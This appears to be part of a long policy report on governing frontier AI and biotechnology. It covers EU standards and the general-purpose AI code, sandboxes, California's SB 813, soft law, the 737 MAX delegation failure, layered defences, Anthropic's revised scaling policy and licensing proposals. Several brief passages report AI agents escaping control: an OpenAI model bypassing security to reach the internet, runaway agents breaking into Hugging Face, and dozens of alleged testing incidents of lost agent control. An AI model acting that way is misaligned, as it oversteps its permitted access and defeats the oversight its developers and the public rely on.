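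The standards were due by August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were originally meant to begin, according to the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the first one, on quality management, came out in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October. It seems to be the only one in force so far.

The adamleonsmith newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. In some areas, the Commission had also asked for standards where no established practice yet existed. European standards have been slow before, and the newsletter notes that revising a cement standard has taken more than a decade.

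Borrowing an international standard did not always work either. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on AI management, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the enquiry would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If a consumer group spotted a flaw at that stage, the standard might still be published with the flaw, unless the Commission refused to cite the standard.

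### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the standards committee JTC 21 represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire about the committee's working groups, so the two counts may cover different people. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

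The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role because it has much of the expertise and will use the standards. This is reasonable, but it could also be the start of regulatory capture. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

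The Commission has kept some ability to judge the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission will also use its own staff for the final checks, although it can hire outside consultants. Using its own staff is probably the right choice, but five of the seven observers belong to the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out, so their work on standards leaves them less time for companies.

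The Commission is also drafting guidelines to use if the remaining standards miss the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

### The code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU chose a code of practice, which it could write faster than a standard. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics and campaigners. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's target date but three weeks before the duties began.

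The Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting of the EU's AI Code. Campaign groups complained to the Ombudsman that these firms had conflicts of interest, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. It is unclear why the number fell. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list, so the code does not cover the makers of the best open-weight models.

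Signing the code changes how a company shows that it complies with the AI Act, but not its duties, since the Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. A signatory can point to the code, while a company that did not sign, such as Meta, has to explain and defend its own methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the code does not create a presumption of compliance, as a standard does, so the AI Office need not accept a signatory's claim that it complies.

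This arrangement saves the AI Office some work because the Office can compare many companies against one document. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, where officials can hear about technical problems early, but companies also get a regular chance to influence how the Office reads the code. The Commission can still question signatories, as it did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in autumn 2026.

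### Supervised testing in sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first for financial technology in 2016, and the AI Act requires every EU country to have access to one for AI. The 2024 text set a deadline of August 2026.

Sandboxes take a lot of staff time. The British authority gave each firm in its first group its own case officer. It accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to that group, and 18 went on to test. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, cites a World Bank finding that such schemes help a few selected firms, while advice centres can reach far more small firms.

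An AI company may also gain less from a sandbox than a financial company does. Ahern points out that the AI Act's sandboxes cannot relax the law for participants, although some financial sandboxes do, and that taking part does not create a presumption that the product complies. Authorities cannot fine a participant that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company must still complete the normal assessment before it sells a high-risk system. Ahern also warns that companies might choose the most convenient national sandbox if countries interpret the Act differently.

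A sandbox takes up the time of the authority's existing experts, at least at first. It can make up for some of that time if officials share what they learn. Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for an early AI sandbox in 2025 and later published guides that any company can use.

### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a much larger role for private firms.

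1. The government sets outcomes that AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which it may choose.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking their clients.
5. The government audits the private regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

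Competition among private regulators could bring in well-paid specialists whom a government cannot hire. It could also reward leniency, since companies might choose whichever regulator is the least strict. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

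Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure results so that private regulators can't win clients by being lenient. That could work for a common harm, such as minor crashes of self-driving cars, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have more crashes. It would work poorly for a rare catastrophe, because a lenient regulator's clients could look just as safe as a strict one's for years.

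California's SB 813 began as a partial version of this idea. The 2025 bill would have let private bodies certify AI developers, and the law firm Pillsbury thought that certification might give a developer a defence in court. By January 2026, the bill also included a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the defence.

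| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What the state defines | Outcomes for AI companies | Criteria for choosing auditors, due by 1 January 2028 |
| Whether companies must take part | Yes | No |
| Who pays the auditor | The company | The company may pay, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
| What a good result is worth | Permission to operate, while it lasts | Evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
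| How the state controls auditors | Audits and loss of licence | Annual reports, and suspension or loss of official status |

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no auditor has official status yet. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The final SB 813 is safer than the original in one respect, because a careless audit cannot protect a company from claims by people it has harmed. It also gives companies less reason to pay for an audit. The companies most confident of passing will probably volunteer first.

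SB 813's rule on fees deals with only part of the conflict of interest, since an auditor who cannot charge extra for a good result may still want to be rehired next year. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and that many auditors falsely reported emissions just under the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

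### The record of soft law

Codes and voluntary standards are forms of soft law. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from around the world. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that participants kept their commitments, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). The rest had one, though that does not prove it works. The count predates ChatGPT and the EU's code.

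Marchant defends soft law anyway, because the realistic alternative is often no law at all. Some experts insisted around 2006 that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can also be enforced indirectly. Leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research unless the scientists show they followed agreed standards. Courts can treat an industry's own code as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore it.

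Thierer's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022) similarly calls soft law the second-best option. Hard law also becomes outdated, and Thierer cites a survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. But he accepts formal regulation, and even bans, for catastrophic and irreversible dangers.

This defence is fairly convincing for ordinary harms in the years before a legislature acts. Marchant admits that companies are harder to persuade when guidelines reduce their profits, and delaying a powerful model would do that. He also observes that companies often follow soft law to avoid stricter rules. If a government made clear that it would never legislate, soft law would probably lose much of its effect.

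### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The most famous example of experts setting their own limits comes from biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

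The scientists matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work needed a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. NIH turned these recommendations into its 1976 guidelines, which it relaxed over the following years as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than the scientists had feared.

Several conditions made this possible. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of them were in universities that depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce the limits by withholding money. Hardly any companies had yet invested in the field. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

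Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most of them worked in public institutions, and that this would be harder once many worked for companies. The few companies that build the most capable AI models, by contrast, have invested enormous sums and compete with one another, and government grants do not constrain them. University biology still resembles the world of 1975 more closely than privately funded startups do.

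### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees.

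An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully updating the documents it gave the FAA. The panel also found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few staff, and saw signs that Boeing had unduly pressured its own employees who acted for the FAA.

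In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's rush to compete with Airbus, its poor assumptions about how pilots would react, and its concealment of information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

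A committee that advised the transportation secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound and needed only improvement. Congress largely agreed, keeping delegation that December but making it stricter. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must itself check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on new safety-critical features.

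Delegation had worked in aviation for decades, and airline travel had become extremely safe. Delegation failed on the Boeing 737 MAX when the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention. AI regulators would start from a weaker position because they have neither the FAA's long experience nor its detailed accident records.

### When delegation adds capacity

Delegating checks adds the most to government capacity when officials can easily test the outside body's work. NIST can test a DNA screener by sending it sequences known to be dangerous or harmless and counting its mistakes. Nobody can yet test an auditor of frontier AI models this way, because there is no agreed set of models with known risks.

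An agency can partly make up for this by repeating a random sample of audits. Suppose private auditors evaluate 100 models a year, and each evaluation takes three people two months. The government would need 50 full-time evaluators to do them all, but only five to repeat one in ten. The agency could not do without those five, and they would need the same access to the models as the auditors, so that they did not depend on a company's account of what mattered.

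The savings are not real if the agency cannot fill even those five posts. Officials would then collect certificates they could not question, and legislators might believe that oversight was in place and see less need to fund more staff. The state also needs a fallback for when outside bodies are late or do poor work. The EU had no adequate substitute when its AI standards were delayed, and it postponed the duties the standards were meant to support.

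By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency, which mostly runs the state's internal administration, must decide what makes an AI auditor competent. SB 813 tells the agency to consult AI companies, auditors and safety experts, but does not itself provide money for staff who could tell when those advisers are wrong.

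## The case that regulation cannot be the first or only layer of control

Auditors and standards bodies help a regulator only if its staff can judge their work. If the staff cannot, or if no agency has authority over the people involved, other safeguards have to prevent harm. Layered control, which engineers call defence in depth, means relying on several partly independent safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. A nuclear reactor, for example, has control rods that stop the reaction and a thick building that holds in radioactive material if the core is damaged anyway.

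The argument for layered control of AI and biotechnology has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Coverage is incomplete. In the United States, a startup funded by investors can work on many pathogens without federal approval. In the EU, a developer need not tell the Commission about a model below the threshold for systemic risk.
2. Rules arrive late. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin 79 months after the Commission proposed the Act.
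3. Detection is often accidental. A garden hose led a code enforcement officer to the Reedley laboratory, and the first public warning about OpenAI's runaway agents came from their victim, Hugging Face.
4. Some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, or bring back people killed by an engineered virus.
5. Therefore, some safeguards must act before a regulator does, or without one.

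The evidence for the first two premises is strong. The premise about detection relies on a few well-known cases, and successful routine inspections rarely make the news, so accidental discoveries may look more typical than they are. The fourth premise is true of only a small share of harms. For example, a court can compensate someone rejected by faulty recruitment software.

### Not first, not sufficient, not needed

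People use this argument to support three different claims, and the premises support only two of them.

| Claim about regulation | What it means | Premises it needs | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not first | Some safeguards must already work when a new danger appears | Rules arrive late, and some harms cannot be undone | Yes, for severe and irreversible harms |
| Not sufficient | Even a good regulator will miss some dangers | Coverage is incomplete, and detection is often accidental | Yes |
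| Not needed | Other safeguards could do the job without enforceable rules | A further premise, that they work about as well without law | No |

The claim that regulation cannot come first concerns timing, not importance. It is weak for harms that a government can repair later, such as pollution from older cars. It also does not hold where a company must wait for a regulator's approval, as with drugs. Where no such approval exists, Qiao and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous abilities before deployment if the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want people to keep the ability to take over from the system or shut it down.

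These premises do not show that regulation is unnecessary, because they cover only the weaknesses of regulators and not the strength of the alternatives. If a town's fire brigade is slow, householders have good reason to install smoke alarms, but the town has no reason to abolish the brigade. Householders may also have smoke alarms because the law requires them.

### What the other layers can stop

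*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to serious harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most rules for AI companies apply to the first two stages. The paper uses the term "adaptation" for measures at the last three, and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

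Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and restrict access to its most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that what the criminal steals is less useful (remedy). None of these measures requires knowing which AI model the criminal used.

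Adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Supervising every developer of models at a fixed level of ability would eventually mean supervising individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

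| Layer | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safeguards | Harmful requests to a model the company runs, theft of its weights, a premature release | Misuse of open-weight models after someone removes the safeguards |
| Suppliers' checks | Orders for dangerous DNA, or from suspicious customers | Pathogens that someone gets elsewhere |
| Professional norms | Careless experiments and publications by people who value their colleagues' respect | Outsiders, and insiders who hide their work |
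| Liability and insurance | Negligence by firms with money to lose | Attackers, and damage larger than a firm can pay for |
| Detection and response | The spread of an outbreak or a computer intrusion | The first victims |
| Public resilience | Long interruptions to food, power or medical care | The original event |

Each layer also has gaps in the area it covers. Edward You represented the FBI when American officials wrote the 2010 guidance on DNA screening. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the officials had to ask both what people were ordering and why. They did much more work on the sequences than on customers' intentions, partly because they had more expertise in sequences.

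### Outbreaks that nobody prevented

In their August 2026 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that prevention alone will not eliminate biological risk. They add five kinds of protection: detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term resilience.

Suppose someone releases an engineered virus from a laboratory that no regulator knew about. Scientists monitoring sewage might find its genetic material before doctors noticed a pattern among their patients. Forensic specialists would look for signs of engineering and try to trace the virus to its maker. Biotechnology companies would lend staff, computers and factories under agreements signed in advance, much as American airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies. Hospitals would test treatments under contracts that had also been negotiated beforehand.

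Early detection matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an alarm raised 12 days earlier comes when there are an eighth as many infections. Detection equipment also helps against natural outbreaks, so it is worth having even if no attack happens.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also hope that good defences will discourage attacks, since an attacker gains less from a virus that hospitals can quickly contain. This is plausible for a government seeking a military advantage, but less convincing for a lone attacker who would be satisfied with a few deaths.

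Most of these layers still need a government even if they can work without a regulator. Sewage monitoring, for example, needs public money even in years without an outbreak. The Belfer report, one of the most detailed plans for layered control in biology, proposes a trust fund with automatic emergency payments. It also calls for the United States to adopt more binding rules, including mandatory DNA screening, tests of high-risk AI systems before release, and biosafety requirements for all laboratories.

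RAND, an American research institute, proposed nine measures in the same month, ranging from restricting risky information and materials to detecting misuse and deterring attackers. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but that "we need this layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Restricting biological data could slow medical research, so Guerra suggests limiting the most sensitive datasets to legitimate scientists and leaving the rest open.

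### Coping with attacks that use AI

Bernardi and colleagues suggest preparing for cyberattacks on power stations or hospitals with better detection of intruders, AI tools for defenders, spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. These measures help against any attacker, including one who uses a foreign open-weight model that no Western agency can regulate.

It is much less certain how well these measures would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Resilience can also mean either preserving an existing system or changing it, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between the two. A hospital could preserve its system by being able to work from paper records for a week, or change it by rebuilding its network to keep intruders away from patient records. It probably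 needs to do both, but they require different skills and budgets.

Adaptation also moves some of the cost of AI from the companies that profit from it to everyone else. A rural hospital gains little from the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, yet may have to pay for new defences. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adapting to warming, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. A levy on frontier developers could pay for some of the defences against AI, but only a government could impose it.

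### When several layers fail together

Suppose three safeguards stand between an attacker and a serious harm, and they fail 20%, 30% and 25% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015

The attack therefore gets through in 1.5% of cases, although no single layer is especially reliable. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers in 10% of cases, and that they fail independently at the old rates in the other 90%:

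0.10 + (0.90 × 0.015) = 0.1135

The attack now gets through in about 11.4% of cases, more than seven times as often as before. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of that, which affects which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Halve the first layer's failure rate, to 10% | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails half the time and has the same shared weakness | 10.7% |
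| Halve the shared cause, to 5% | 6.4% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails half the time but lacks the shared weakness | 5.7% |

Adding a mediocre safeguard with a different weakness can therefore do more good than greatly improving an existing one. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI or engineered pathogens. Attackers may also try more than once. Even if the safeguards fail independently and each attempt has only a 1.5% chance of success, someone who makes 20 separate attempts has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

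Several causes could realistically make more than one layer of control fail at once. An AI company's filters, a DNA supplier's software and a hospital's tests may all look for known pathogens, so an unfamiliar one could get past all of them. The Belfer report recommends sequencing that does not target particular pathogens, which would reduce this weakness. Several American rules do not apply to laboratories without federal funding. NIST houses the centre that tests frontier models, and it must also verify DNA screeners, so a gap in its funding could affect controls on both AI and biology.

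Layers of control inside one company are especially likely to fail together, because the same executives decide how much time and money each one gets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers generally use multiple layers of technical defence against misuse, but a rushed launch could weaken all of them. If developers, auditors and officials all used the same AI model to review evidence, a flaw in that model could mislead every group. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in faced a similar problem when they relied on an OpenAI model to read the records.

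Some proposals link layers of control. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends screening metadata or audit logs before DNA synthesis. A supplier could then see something about how a customer produced a design as well as the sequence. But if suppliers began to trust a clean log and checked the sequence less carefully, a forged log would defeat both checks.

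### Anthropic's promise to pause

Developers' own safeguards are usually the first layer of control for a new AI model, but competition can weaken them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models that reached specified levels of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

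Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
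- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- Some safeguards were beyond any single company. RAND had concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

An Anthropic executive explained why the company had eased its AI safety restrictions, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is good evidence that a voluntary promise can fail when keeping it would put a company behind its competitors.

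Anthropic says the original policy did lead it to build better filters for dangerous biological content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU later required developers to have such frameworks, and the voluntary versions gave their lawmakers a model to copy.

Companies have also continued to slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, and that no security incident prompted this. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release and limits on employees' use of it. Anthropic will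 also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security controls to reach the internet.

These delays show that a company will sometimes wait despite competition, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so again. A company that decides case by case may decide differently when a rival is ahead. Anthropic can also change its written policy without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

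*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends voluntary action as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to adopt them. But Amodei also asks for binding law, including risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development. He suggests Congress could let CAISSI, the federal testing centre, decide when a pause is warranted. Anthropic's account of the competitive pressure could still be right even though the company would gain commercially from a law that made its competitors wait too.

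### Suing after the harm

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The suit did not need a new AI law because it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers interference with rights the public shares. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

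California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. But judges can count more broadly. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting hundreds of thousands of misleading marketing materials and messages as violations.

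OpenAI says that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General is also trying to make OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pay personally.

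Liability comes after the harm, but a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to be careful beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues make the same point about penalties in general, which can deter people long before a court imposes them. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information, though California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other limited material (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

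Liability is least effective at deterring the largest harms. A startup with $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay for only 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent damage on that scale. Deterrence also requires that someone can trace the harm to its source, which is difficult when the cause is a modified open-weight model or an unlabelled vial.

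Insurance can help with the first problem. If a law requires a company to carry enough cover, the insurer has a reason to inspect it before anything goes wrong. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and their insurers inspect the plants. The act also caps the industry's total liability, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurers seem similarly cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harms from generative AI. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and no such records exist for unprecedented catastrophes.

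Governments can use the threat of liability to strengthen other layers of control. The Belfer report suggests legal protection, or "safe harbors", for companies that arrange independent audits, test their systems thoroughly and screen DNA sequences. This could persuade more companies to take precautions. But if the audits are poor, the public loses some of the protection that lawsuits provide and gains little in return.

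### Agencies that governments paid for

Critics of the whole argument reply that weak regulation is a political choice. Governments have built capable agencies for aviation, nuclear power and medicines, all of which need scarce experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors working full-time at the country's nuclear plants. In 2024 it had nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million, mostly from industry fees. That is more than ten times the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks the federal AI testing centre needs. The EU has about 71 people enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. Neither the US nor the EU has come close to testing what a well-funded AI regulator could do.

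This reply is strong against the claim that governments will always lack the capacity to regulate. It is weaker against the claim that regulation cannot come first, because the older agencies gained many of their powers after disasters. Congress required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. It created the FAA's predecessor in 1958, after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128. Those disasters were terrible, but they were small enough for the country to learn from. An engineered pandemic might not be, so a government cannot safely wait for the first one before hiring inspectors.

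Nuclear power also shows how much voluntary layers of control can depend on law. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant's owner then paid much more attention to the problems. The institute pressed the owner's board to act, and senior executives left.

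The White House seems to have similar influence over AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies have good reason to cooperate, since the administration had already used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

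### Licensing and decentralised governance

Requiring a licence is the most direct way to make regulation the first layer of control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that industry self-regulation was an important first step but would not be enough, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, are hard to remove from a deployed model and can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what developers are doing, and ways to enforce compliance. Its strongest proposal was to require a licence to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. It also warned that licensing could reduce innovation and lead to regulatory capture.

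Belfield built on that work in 2024 with a plan to introduce licensing in stages. Developers would first tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators prepare. Regulators might eventually approve each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches, and decide after independent tests whether the developer could release the model. A developer that refused to take part could not accumulate the advanced chips it needed. Introducing licensing in stages would give regulators time to hire experts before they had to make the hardest decisions.

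Thierer argues that regulators cannot oversee every innovation, and that trying to do so spreads their staff and money too thin. He therefore prefers soft law for most technologies, with lawsuits and product recalls when something goes wrong. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would hold back new AI regulation, and in May 2025 he told a House subcommittee that he supported a moratorium on state AI laws.

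Their positions overlap more than this suggests. Thierer still wants formal rules for catastrophic and irreversible dangers, and says that soft law operates in the shadow of hard law. Anderljung was the senior author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which argues that controls on developers will become less practical as AI spreads. They disagree mainly about which dangers justify requiring a licence before anyone has been hurt, and whether an agency could judge those dangers competently.

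Thierer's case is strongest for the thousands of companies that build ordinary products on someone else's model. Licensing each one would overwhelm the agency and protect large firms from competition. The case for licensing is more persuasive for the few developers of the most capable models, because officials can find them easily and a delay of several weeks does far less harm than an irreversible mistake. Licensing would still do little about weights that a foreign company posts online, or a biology laboratory that regulators don't know about.

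American lawmakers have moved towards licensing. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. By early December there were three serious proposals to create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models without overriding stricter state laws: a revised FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

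Schiff's bill goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could improve on the present arrangement by setting out what companies must show and allowing them to challenge a refusal. But the new regulator would need its own evaluators before the licensing duty began. Otherwise it would have to approve models it did not understand or hold up safe ones while it learned. All three proposals will need to start again in the new Congress in January, and until one passes, Anthropic and OpenAI will decide for themselves how long their delays last.
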